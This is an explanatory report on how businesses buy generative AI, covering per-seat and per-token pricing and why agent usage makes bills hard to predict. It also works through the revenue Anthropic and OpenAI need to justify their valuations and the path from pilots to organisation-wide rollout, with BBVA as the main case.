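# Enterprise adoption of generative AI and the usage and contracts needed to justify AI company valuations

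## How companies buy generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions in response to instructions. The products that businesses buy mostly run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue or answer the text they receive. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the leading models. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at many times their current revenue, and they expect businesses to supply much of the additional revenue needed to justify those valuations. Whether businesses will do so depends partly on what they get when they buy generative AI and how they pay for it.

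### What a company buys

The most familiar purchase is a chat assistant for staff. Employees type questions or upload documents and get answers, as they might at home, but the employer controls the accounts. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, as a managed service with central administration and security controls, and says it does not train new models on customers' data by default.

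Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex open and edit the files of a software project, run the program and try again if it fails. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated business spending at $34.0 billion on coding tools and $25.0 billion on chatbots, together about three quarters of what businesses spend on AI applications. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic, which sells both, so it has a financial interest in high estimates.

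Many companies also get generative AI in software they already use. Microsoft sells Copilot with its office programs, Salesforce sells agents that handle customer enquiries, and Atlassian, which makes Jira for tracking projects and Confluence for storing documents, has an assistant called Rovo.

The last route is to connect software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, instead of buying a ready-made product. A retailer's engineers could write a program that sends each complaint to a model and gets back a draft reply, without any employee opening a chat window. According to the research firm Sacra, developers can reach Anthropic's Claude models this way directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and can build them into their own products.

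### Seats and tokens

A seat is a licence for one employee at a fixed price per month or year. OpenAI defines it as paid capacity that the customer can assign to an employee and that is separate from the person using it. For ChatGPT Business, one of its workplace plans, OpenAI charges $20 a month for a standard seat on an annual plan and $100 for a premium seat with higher limits.

Under usage-based pricing, customers pay for what they consume, which for language models is usually measured in tokens. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, roughly a short word or part of a word. Suppliers quote prices per million tokens. In July 2026 SpendHound, a software-purchasing service, listed Anthropic's prices at between $1 and $50 per million, depending on the model. OpenAI's token-based enterprise contracts set separate rates for input (the text that goes into the model), output (the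 text that comes out) and cached input (recently processed text that the system can reuse more cheaply). At $10 per million tokens, a question and answer totalling 2,000 tokens costs two cents.

Suppliers have been moving their business customers from per-seat towards per-token pricing. Anthropic used to advertise seats that "include enough usage for a typical workday". In April 2026, Tarre reported in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* that its enterprise customers would pay a small seat fee for access, pay for every token on top, and commit to a minimum monthly spend that Anthropic would set from its own estimate of their use. Anthropic's current rules, in *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, still charge separately for seats and usage, and customers on older contracts move to this system when they renew. By November a seat cost $20 a month, with a minimum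 of 20 seats, according to the software vendor Runbear.

OpenAI combines seat-based and usage-based pricing. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, a Business seat includes a usage allowance, while Enterprise customers draw on a shared pool of credits or pay in dollars for their tokens. When an Enterprise pool runs out, work can continue and OpenAI can bill for the excess, which has no limit by default.

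Software firms are making the same change, less uniformly. Salesforce sells its agents by the credit, conversation, user or resolved enquiry, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026). Atlassian set 3 December 2026 as the date to begin billing for most of its new meters, which count AI credits, steps in automated workflows and some customer requests that an agent settles without human help. Nordqvist's *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (2026) attributes the change to the number of employees no longer indicating how much work a company runs through the software. Since 1 December, Microsoft has turned usage billing on by default for new Copilot Business licences bought through its resellers, which led Frontier to call the seat a "cover charge" in *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales*.

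Whether a company pays per seat or per token determines who bears the risk of heavy use. With a flat fee per seat, the seller loses money on heavy users and makes it back on employees who never log in. With per-token pricing, the customer bears that risk. Seat revenue also can't exceed headcount times the price per seat. Token revenue has no such limit, which benefits the seller, but it can fall to zero unless the contract sets a minimum.

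### Why agents make the bill hard to predict

An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by calling a model repeatedly, sending the whole history of the task with each call. Suppose an employee asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model receives the request and returns an instruction to open a file. The agent software fetches the file and sends it to the model along with the original request. The model then returns an edit, and the software runs a test and sends the model everything so far, including the test result.

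Resending the history with every call makes agents expensive. If every step adds 5,000 tokens to the history, the first call contains 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the twentieth 100,000. The total over 20 steps is 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million input tokens. Doubling the number of steps to 40 nearly quadruples the total, to 4.1 million.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use by giving 500 real software faults to agents running on eight models, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code of several turns. The most expensive of the four runs on a given fault typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Accuracy levelled off as cost rose, and in the expensive runs agents more often viewed and edited the same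 files repeatedly. Customers also pay for failed attempts. Newer models have since replaced those in the experiment, so the exact ratios may have changed, but Anthropic still lists resending the full conversation among the reasons long Claude Code sessions use so many tokens.

A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees buys 1,000 seats at $20 a month each, with usage included. It pays $20,000 a month and can budget $240,000 for next year. Suppose instead that the $20 covers only access, and that an average agent task uses two million tokens, most of them cheap cached input, and costs $2. There are 20 working days in a month.

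| Month | Employees running agents | Tasks per person per day | Cost per task | Seat fees | Usage charges | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 300 | 2 | $2 | $20,000 | $24,000 | $44,000 |
| June | 800 | 6 | $2 | $20,000 | $192,000 | $212,000 |
| September | 800 | 6 | $4 | $20,000 | $384,000 | $404,000 |

Between March and June, more people started using the agents and gave them more tasks. By September, they had switched to a model that costs twice as much per task. The company's bill rose ninefold, even though it hired nobody and bought no new product.

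In a company of any size, the erratic cost of single tasks explains little of this, because random variation averages out. Even if the cost of a task had a standard deviation as large as its mean, the total for March's 12,000 tasks would vary by only about 1%, provided the tasks were independent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) also found a narrower spread than Bai and colleagues did, a factor of 1.34 between runs of an identical task, and concluded that the distribution of costs is easy to predict. Average token spending did change with the prompt, rising by 29.7% when a full description of the problem was cut down to plain prose. So a company can learn its cost per task from a small trial, but not how many tasks its staff will think of once everyone has access, which model they will choose, or how many agents they will leave running on a timer overnight.

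Actual bills fall within the hypothetical range. Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code across its enterprise customers at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month. For 1,000 developers, that is $150,000 to $250,000 a month. An earlier version of the guidance, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, gave $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month per developer, so a customer that budgeted from it would have badly underestimated its bill.

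Anthropic lets administrators set spending limits for each employee and for the whole organisation, and work stops when someone reaches one. The control panel shows how many "member-days" the company has lost to its limits this month and where the heaviest users may need higher limits. This information is useful to managers, but it also encourages them to buy more usage.

### Who gets the money

Model developers train models and sell access to them through APIs and as finished products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Menlo Ventures estimates that the leading developers receive 69% of what businesses spend on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing power and resell other firms' models. This suits customers that already have an account and a negotiated contract with one of them. Software firms such as Salesforce sell products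 built on models.

Some companies play several roles in this market. Google develops its own models, resells Anthropic's, supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns part of it. Amazon sells Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service and held a stake in Anthropic that Fortune (2026) valued at roughly $74 billion on paper. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud services.

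If a bank pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, Amazon might keep $20 (an invented figure) and pass $80 to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI, on certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, records only the part it keeps. Anthropic's method would therefore show $100 in revenue from this sale and OpenAI's would show $80, although the cash received is the same. The effect on total revenue is modest. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%.

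Much of the money then goes back to the cloud companies, because the models run on their machines. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the share-offering prospectus cited in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Anthropic's operating profit that quarter was about 8% of revenue. The next quarter it made an operating loss of about 3% of revenue, based on figures in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which attributes the swing to computing capacity that Anthropic had bought at short notice.

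If the bank buys from a software firm instead, the firm records the bank's $100 as revenue and spends perhaps $30 of it on tokens, which the model developer also records as revenue. The sellers' combined revenue is then $130, although the bank spent $100.

### From a first trial to a share price

Adoption, meaning that a company uses generative AI at all, is the first in a series of conditions that a valuation depends on. The invented company above counts as an adopter in both March and September, so a survey that measured only adoption would show no change even though the company's spending rose ninefold. Depth of use, meaning the number of people, tasks and tokens involved, accounts for the increase.

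Heavy use by customers gives AI companies dependable income only if those customers are committed by contract, and the companies' revenue is less secure than its growth suggests. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by consumption, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar for *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The advisory firm Forrester, in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, noted that some organisations had already pulled back because of usage costs, and advised its clients to resist long contracts.

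Revenue has to cover the cloud companies' share, computing and staff before any of it becomes profit, and investors pay today for the profit they expect years from now. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion before its share offering required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year, so its annual revenue would have to reach between five and nearly seven times that rate.

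## The revenue that a valuation requires

PitchBook's estimate of the revenue Anthropic needs in 2030 depends on guesses about the company's future profit margin and how much investors will then pay for each dollar of profit. Changing either guess can move the required revenue by hundreds of billions of dollars. The calculation is simple, and much of the dispute over whether AI companies are overvalued is about its inputs.

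### What investors are paying

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the most of any IPO on record (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company had been marketing the shares at $70 to $78 (Reuters, 2026, *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism*). They closed at just over $97 on the first day and below $83 as late as 25 November. They then rose for six sessions in a row, to $121.04 on 3 December (MarketWatch, 2026, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*).

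A company's valuation is its share price times its number of shares, and published valuations of Anthropic differ because there are two ways to count the shares. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives a valuation of more than $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50, which implies about 18 billion shares. This "fully diluted" count includes shares that don't exist yet but that employees and others have a right to claim, for example through stock options. MarketWatch's figure of $1.58 trillion at $121.04 implies 13 billion shares, presumably those already issued. The larger count is better here because anyone who claims shares later will also have a claim to part of the profits. Using that count, Anthropic's valuation was about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, $1.75 trillion at the first day's close and $2.2 trillion on 3 December.

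OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. In early November investors gave it $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Such a valuation is weaker evidence of a company's worth than a market price, because a small group of investors negotiates the price of the new shares, often with protections that ordinary shareholders don't get, and the valuation applies that price to every share. The valuation also predates reports that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to media cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

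At these valuations, investors are paying about 32 times annualised revenue for Anthropic and 25 times for OpenAI.

### From a valuation to a revenue figure

Suppose investors buy a company today for V and want a yearly return of r for n years. By the end, the company has to be worth V(1 + r)^n. Its worth at that point will be its yearly profit times M, the price-to-earnings multiple, which is the amount investors pay for each dollar of yearly profit. Profit is revenue, R, times the net profit margin, m, which is the share of revenue left after all costs and tax. So

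R × m × M = V(1 + r)^n

and dividing both sides by m × M gives the required revenue:

R = V(1 + r)^n / (m × M)

At the IPO price, V is $1.5 trillion. For investors to earn 10% a year for five years, it has to grow to $2.42 trillion. If investors in 2031 pay 25 times profit, Anthropic will need an annual profit of about $97 billion, which at a 25% margin requires revenue of about $387 billion. For comparison, Meta, which MarketWatch valued at $1.63 trillion on 3 December, made a profit of $62 billion on revenue of $165 billion in 2024.

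The table shows the calculation under different assumptions. Growth starts from Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion, except in the last row, where it starts from OpenAI's $50 billion.

| Assumptions | Required revenue per year | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion, 10% return, 5 years, 25% margin, multiple of 25 | $387 billion | 42% |
| Same, with a 15% margin | $644 billion | 57% |
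| Same, with a 15% return | $483 billion | 48% |
| Same, with a 15% margin and a 15% return | $805 billion | 64% |
| Same, with a multiple of 35 | $276 billion | 32% |
| Same, over 10 years | $623 billion | 25% |
| Same, at the 3 December valuation of $2.2 trillion | $567 billion | 53% |
| OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, other assumptions as in the first row | $322 billion | 45% |

The formula uses only the product of margin and multiple, so a company with a 25% margin and a multiple of 15 needs the same $644 billion in revenue as one with a 15% margin and a multiple of 25. Allowing ten years instead of five raises the required revenue but greatly lowers the yearly growth rate needed to justify the same price, provided the growth lasts all ten years.

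If a company's profits grow at a constant rate g for ever, its multiple is the share of profit it pays out divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors require. If the company pays out all its profit and r is 10%, a multiple of 25 requires profits to grow 6% a year for ever, since 1 / (0.10 − 0.06) = 25. No company can outgrow the whole economy for ever, so in practice a multiple of 25 means that investors in 2031 still expect some years of fast growth. With permanent growth of 3%, the multiple would be about 14 and the required revenue $676 billion.

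Ten-year US Treasury bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua, so investors have little reason to accept a similar return from Anthropic shares, which are riskier. Anthropic would need to reach $306 billion in revenue to return even 5% a year.

OpenAI's revenue stalled recently, and a pause raises the growth it needs in other years. If revenue stayed at $50 billion for one of the five years, it would have to grow by 59% a year in the other four to reach $322 billion.

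### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that today's shareholders will still own the whole company in five years. If the number of shares grows by 3% a year (an invented rate), each existing share's portion of the profits shrinks by about 14%, and the required revenue rises from $387 billion to $448 billion. New shares harm existing shareholders less when the company sells them at a fair price, because it can earn a return on the cash. Anthropic had raised $119.5 billion this way by its second day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. Shares granted to staff bring in no cash, but they save on wages. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but an "adjusted" profit of $1.6 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The adjusted figure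 excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts, which together came to about 14% of revenue.

Dividends lower the required revenue, because shareholders receive part of their return along the way. A dividend of 1% a year would reduce the required revenue from $387 billion to $369 billion. Cash in the bank also lowers it. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) put Anthropic's cash at more than $100 billion, about 7% of the IPO valuation, though a company buying this much computing power is unlikely to keep it.

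The chance of failure matters more. If there is a one-in-five chance that the shares end up worthless, investors need a better result in the other four cases to average 10% a year, and the required revenue rises to $387 billion / 0.8, or $483 billion. The table gives the same figure for a 15% return with no chance of failure, so investors who say they want 15% from a risky company may expect 10% after allowing for the companies that fail. With the 3% yearly growth in the number of shares included as well, the requirement is $560 billion.

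Uncertainty can also work in the buyer's favour, because a fair price reflects the average outcome, and a small chance of enormous success can raise that average a great deal. If Anthropic had a one-in-four chance of $1.2 trillion in revenue and a three-in-four chance of $120 billion, the average would be $390 billion. With the same margin and multiple in both cases, $1.5 trillion would be a fair price, even though buyers would probably be disappointed.

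### How unusual the growth would be

*The Base Rate Book* (Michael Mauboussin and colleagues, Credit Suisse, 2016), which uses company records going back to 1950, found that large companies' sales grow more slowly on average than small companies' and that their growth rates vary less. Very fast growth is therefore rare for a company with sales as large as Anthropic's. The annual reports of five of the most successful technology companies show how fast their sales grew in the five years after they reached about that size.

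| Company | Starting revenue | Revenue five years later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $65 billion (2010) | $234 billion (2015) | 29% |
| Amazon | $61 billion (2012) | $178 billion (2017) | 24% |
| Alphabet | $66 billion (2014) | $162 billion (2019) | 20% |
| Meta | $71 billion (2019) | $165 billion (2024) | 18% |
| Microsoft | $62 billion (2010) | $94 billion (2015) | 8% |
| Anthropic, required at the IPO price | $68 billion (2026) | $387 billion (2031) | 42% |

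These companies are an optimistic comparison, since they are famous partly because they kept growing. Amazon reached almost exactly the required revenue, with sales of $386 billion in 2020, but it took eight years. If Anthropic also took eight years, someone who bought at $83 would earn about 6% a year with the other base assumptions unchanged, one percentage point more than a Treasury bond pays.

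Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, is the main exception. Its revenue was $61 billion in the year to January 2024 and more than tripled in the next two years, so growth well above 42% is possible at this size, at least for a while. But Nvidia sells mainly to cloud and AI companies. Its sales reflect how much those companies were willing to invest, not how much a bank or a retailer will pay for the resulting AI products.

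Anthropic's revenue has grown far faster than the formula requires. It rose from about $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third, or roughly 40% in three months, while the formula requires 42% in a year. But growth was already slowing, since revenue had nearly tripled in the previous quarter. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates how uncertainty about future growth affects the return to a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gives revenue of about $82 billion next year, while the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the prospectus gives $193 billion. If revenue then grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years starting from $60 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year in the low case and 11.4% to 13.9% in the high one.

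The five-year sum is just as sensitive to next year's result. If Anthropic's revenue is $193 billion in 2027, it could reach $387 billion in 2031 by growing 19% a year, about as fast as Alphabet and Meta grew. If 2027 revenue is only $82 billion, it would have to grow 47% a year. The historical comparison is therefore a much stronger objection if the slowdown continues than if revenue grows very rapidly for one more year.

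### Starting from the data centres

Another way to estimate the revenue AI needs is to start from data-centre spending instead of share prices. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, popularised this method in June 2024 in his essay *AI's $600B Question*. He took Nvidia's expected data-centre sales of about $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips are only about half the cost of an AI data centre, with energy and buildings among the other costs. He then doubled the total again to give the companies using the computing power a 50% gross margin. The result, $600 billion, was the revenue needed to pay back one year's investment, and AI companies were earning only a small fraction of it. Sequoia had invested in OpenAI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

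In September 2025 the consultancy Bain & Company estimated that meeting demand for AI computing would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year by 2030. If cloud companies can sustainably invest about a quarter of their revenue, that spending requires $2 trillion in annual revenue, and Bain expected the industry to fall $800 billion short. Two months later, analysts at the bank JPMorgan calculated that earning a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030 would take about $650 billion in revenue a year in perpetuity. They compared this to every iPhone user paying about $35 a month.

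The estimates vary widely partly because they measure different things. Cahn estimated the revenue needed to pay back a single year's investment, JPMorgan the revenue needed to give investors a fixed return on several years of investment, and Bain the revenue needed for the industry to keep building at its 2030 pace.

In November 2026 the Financial Times applied the method to Anthropic, whose prospectus lists about $900.9 billion in future purchase commitments and leases. The newspaper calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $602 billion a year to earn a 20% after-tax return on that sum, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). A 20% return would be about $180 billion a year, so the calculation implies a profit margin of about 30%.

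This is a much harder test than the one shareholders need Anthropic to pass. At 25 times profit, a company earning $180 billion would be worth $4.5 trillion. If Anthropic reached that value by 2031, even someone who bought at the 3 December price would make about 15% a year. The calculation also treats the commitments as money invested up front, but much of that money will go on computing that Anthropic pays for as it uses it. Anthropic needs to cover those costs and make a profit, but it doesn't need to earn 20% a year on the total of its future bills.

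The data-centre method tests whether AI as a whole will earn enough to pay for the buildings and chips, while the valuation formula tests whether one company will earn enough to reward the people who buy its shares today. The results can differ. Data centres could pay for themselves while Anthropic's shareholders lose money, if Google won the customers or competition pushed prices down to cost. If cloud companies built too much and had to rent out computing power at a loss, their shareholders would suffer but the AI companies renting from them would benefit. Anthropic would benefit less if its commitments fixed the price in advance.

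The two kinds of estimate also can't be added together, because the money Anthropic passes on to Amazon for computing helps justify both Anthropic's share price and Amazon's data centre.

### Is the price fair?

Leaving aside what the formula omits, someone who bought Anthropic at $83 and wants 10% a year has to accept four premises:

1. Anthropic's revenue will reach about $387 billion a year by 2031.
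2. It will keep 25% of that as profit after tax.
3. Investors will then pay 25 times its yearly profit.
4. A return of 10% a year is enough for the risk.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, makes perhaps the most careful case for the revenue in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), which values Anthropic from its filing. He thinks revenue of nearly $1 trillion by 2036 is reasonable, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion, and he puts the company's fair value at $1.48 trillion, according to 智通财经's Chinese-language report *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). Reaching $1 trillion would take growth of 31% a year for ten years. Apple, the fastest-growing of the five companies in the table above, grew slightly more slowly than that over five years. OpenAI's stalled revenue is another reason for doubt, since OpenAI sells similar products to similar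 customers. Anthropic's five largest customers also supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reported, so decisions by a few customers could slow its growth noticeably.

The margin is the premise with the least evidence. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin rose from −13% in the first quarter of 2026 to 19% in the second, but that figure excludes pay in shares, and the company was back to an operating loss in the third quarter. Damodaran assumed an operating margin of a little over 27%. After corporation tax at 21%, this leaves a net margin of 21% or 22%, which raises the required revenue to about $450 billion. The economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) argued in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* that Anthropic's spending commitments would make a $2 trillion valuation very hard to justify. Spread evenly over ten years, the $900.9 billion of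 commitments would be about $90 billion a year, more than the company's annualised revenue today. Commitments like these are affordable if revenue grows as planned. If it doesn't, the company still has to pay them and its margin disappears, so the first two premises would probably fail together.

The usual argument for the multiple is a comparison with other shares. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August investors expected an IPO at $2 trillion, which was 43 times Anthropic's last disclosed revenue, and that some listed AI companies had even higher multiples. This shows only that Anthropic was cheaper relative to revenue than those companies, which could all be overvalued. The comparison also uses revenue in a boom year, while the formula needs a multiple of profit in 2031, when Anthropic will be several times larger and, if history is a guide, growing more slowly.

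A 10% return is about five percentage points more than a Treasury bond pays, which might be enough for a large, established company. But Anthropic's shares rose by nearly half in six trading days, most of its customers can leave at short notice, and its main products are only a few years old. A required return of 15% seems more appropriate, and it raises the required revenue to $483 billion with the margin unchanged.

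According to Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*, the research firm New Constructs gave Anthropic that label, calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require twice Nvidia's profits by 2035, and suggested that the company might be worth $144 billion. Damodaran's estimate, published the same month, was ten times higher. This gap supports the finance professor Phalippou's argument, in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), that the inputs to such valuations matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product is so new.

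Phalippou's objection is a good one against anyone who claims to know what Anthropic is worth. It is weaker against the required-revenue formula, which makes no forecast and only calculates what a buyer has to believe. On that basis, the IPO price was defensible for a buyer who expected at least one more year of very fast growth and a margin that Anthropic had not yet earned. The December price is harder to defend. Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion was close to the IPO valuation, but by 3 December Anthropic's market value was above his figure on either share count, and almost 50% above it on the fully diluted count.

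## From pilot to organisation-wide deployment

AI companies could get much of the growth needed to justify their valuations by selling more to existing customers. In May 2024 the Spanish bank BBVA gave about 3,300 employees access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. In December 2025 it agreed to extend access to all 120,000 employees, about 36 times as many. Many trials, however, never lead to a larger purchase.

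### The stages of deployment

A company typically passes through five stages, although it may skip some, and it is often at different stages with different tools.

| Stage | Who pays | Who may use it | What the company must build | What it measures | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial use | Employees, or nobody if the tool is free | Nobody, officially | Nothing | Nothing | A few consumer subscriptions |
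| Pilot | An innovation or IT budget | A chosen group, for a few months | Security and legal review, sample data, basic training | Use, time saved, errors | Small, and may end with the trial |
| First live use | The department that benefits | Staff who do one particular job | Access to current data, checks on output, a new procedure for that job | Cost, speed and quality of the job | Small but continuing |
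| Several departments | Departmental budgets or central IT | Often thousands of staff | Shared permissions, support, wider training, spending limits | Active users and cost by department | Grows with seats and tasks |
| Organisation-wide | A continuing central budget | Nearly everyone | Connections to the main systems, changed procedures and jobs | Use across the workforce, effects on costs and sales | Large, often at a discount |

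*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, found that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed said they regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. The first figure includes companies where only some staff use such tools, so it is not the share of workers who use them. When an employer buys licences, employees may cancel their own paid subscriptions, so the supplier gains somewhat less than the value of the new contract.

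Moving from a pilot to live use is hardest for systems built for a specific task. A pilot can run on copied documents while an engineer watches for mistakes. In live use, the system needs current data and must not show employees files they aren't authorised to see, and someone has to be responsible for its errors. Funding also moves from an innovation budget, which exists to pay for experiments, to a department's operating budget, where spending on AI leaves less for other things. Chat assistants need much less preparation, and employees are often already using them for real work during the pilot.

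### BBVA's rollout

BBVA began its rollout by reviewing risk, legal questions and compliance with European data-protection law. It says the review took only two months because senior managers were closely involved. The bank then spread its first licences across roles and regions instead of giving them to a technical team. According to OpenAI, "champions" from 21 business areas and regions ran workshops for their colleagues, as did advanced users called "wizards", and the bank tracked engagement, productivity and feedback. It also trained 250 senior managers, including the chief executive and the chair.

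BBVA reported that 83% of licence holders used ChatGPT every week five months after the launch, and that they had built nearly 3,000 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a specific task. One drafts answers to the roughly 40,000 legal questions that a team of nine lawyers receives from branch managers each year. According to OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025), more than 3,000 employees in Peru use an assistant that cut the time to handle a query from about seven and a half minutes to one. Employees had built more than 20,000 custom GPTs by November 2025 and used about 4,000 of them frequently.

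BBVA increased its licences to 11,000 in May 2025. The bank attributed the expansion to demand from business areas in all its countries and said that users saved an average of 2.8 hours a week, by employees' own estimates. The organisation-wide agreement followed in December. OpenAI (2025) described it as a multi-year programme covering 25 countries, with training and tools for building agents connected to the bank's systems. BBVA has also added Google's Gemini, so OpenAI still has to compete for the bank's spending.

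Neither company has published the price. Gulf Times used a standard business rate of $25 per user per month to suggest that the deal was worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The last column of the table applies that rate to every stage.

| Date | Licences | Share of workforce | Reported use | Yearly revenue at $25 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 3,300 | 3% | 83% weekly after five months | $1.0 million |
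| May 2025 | 11,000 | 9% | 83% daily in May, 83% weekly in November | $3.3 million |
| December 2025 | 120,000 | 94% | Just over half of all staff weekly in 2026 | $36 million |

Published figures for BBVA's use of AI after the full rollout are inconsistent. OpenAI (2026) says that more than 100,000 BBVA employees use ChatGPT Enterprise and that over 70% of them are active, but the same page describes this as monthly use in one place and weekly in another. If it is weekly, about 70,000 people use ChatGPT each week, or 55% of the 127,174 employees BBVA had in December 2025. That fits the bank's statement that over half of its staff use generative AI tools weekly. El Plural's *BBVA lanza una previsión contundente sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 employees use AI daily, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. The newspaper probably confused having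 a licence with using it.

The drop from 83% to just over half is unsurprising, because the first licences were scarce, which BBVA says created demand, and probably went to people who wanted them. From May 2025 to the full rollout, the number of licences rose elevenfold, but the number of weekly users rose only about sevenfold. A supplier that projected the pilot's usage onto the whole workforce would therefore expect far too many users. OpenAI earns money from unused licences until the contract comes up for renewal, when the bank has a good reason to ask for fewer licences or a lower price.

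Nearly all of this evidence comes from the bank or its supplier. *The Hidden Demand for AI Inside Your Company* (Alfaro, Cabrales and colleagues, 2026), published in Harvard Business Review, presented BBVA as a model for other companies, but Alfaro heads AI adoption at the bank.

Employers can also push usage up artificially. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month, so the company required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure. Another 31.2% of employees used it for the first time in the following month. But 95% of users submitted no more than 220 queries, and 31% of the queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

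The company later lowered the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare branches under the two rules. The lower target cut the number of queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the reduction. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, while a supplier that charged by the token would have lost revenue.

### How far companies have got

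The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies of all sizes in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 44% said they were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. The share still experimenting fell from 32% to 22%, while the share running pilots rose from 30% to 34%.

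Companies are therefore moving forward slowly. If none moved backwards, at most about one in five of those piloting in 2025 (six of 30 percentage points) had reached scaling a year later. This estimate is rough because the respondents were not all the same people in both years. The share of AI users at the scaling stage grew by about 16%, whereas Anthropic's revenue has to grow by 42% a year to justify its IPO price under the base assumptions. Most of that growth would have to come from something other than companies moving up a stage, such as heavier use by companies already at the scaling stage.

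Heavier use by existing customers has contributed a lot to growth so far. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which gave them access to records that outsiders can't see.

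"Scaling" is also a looser category than organisation-wide deployment, because a company can be scaling AI long before most of its staff use it. One respondent answers for a whole company and decides what the word means. McKinsey sells advice on deploying AI, so it benefits when executives believe their competitors are ahead.

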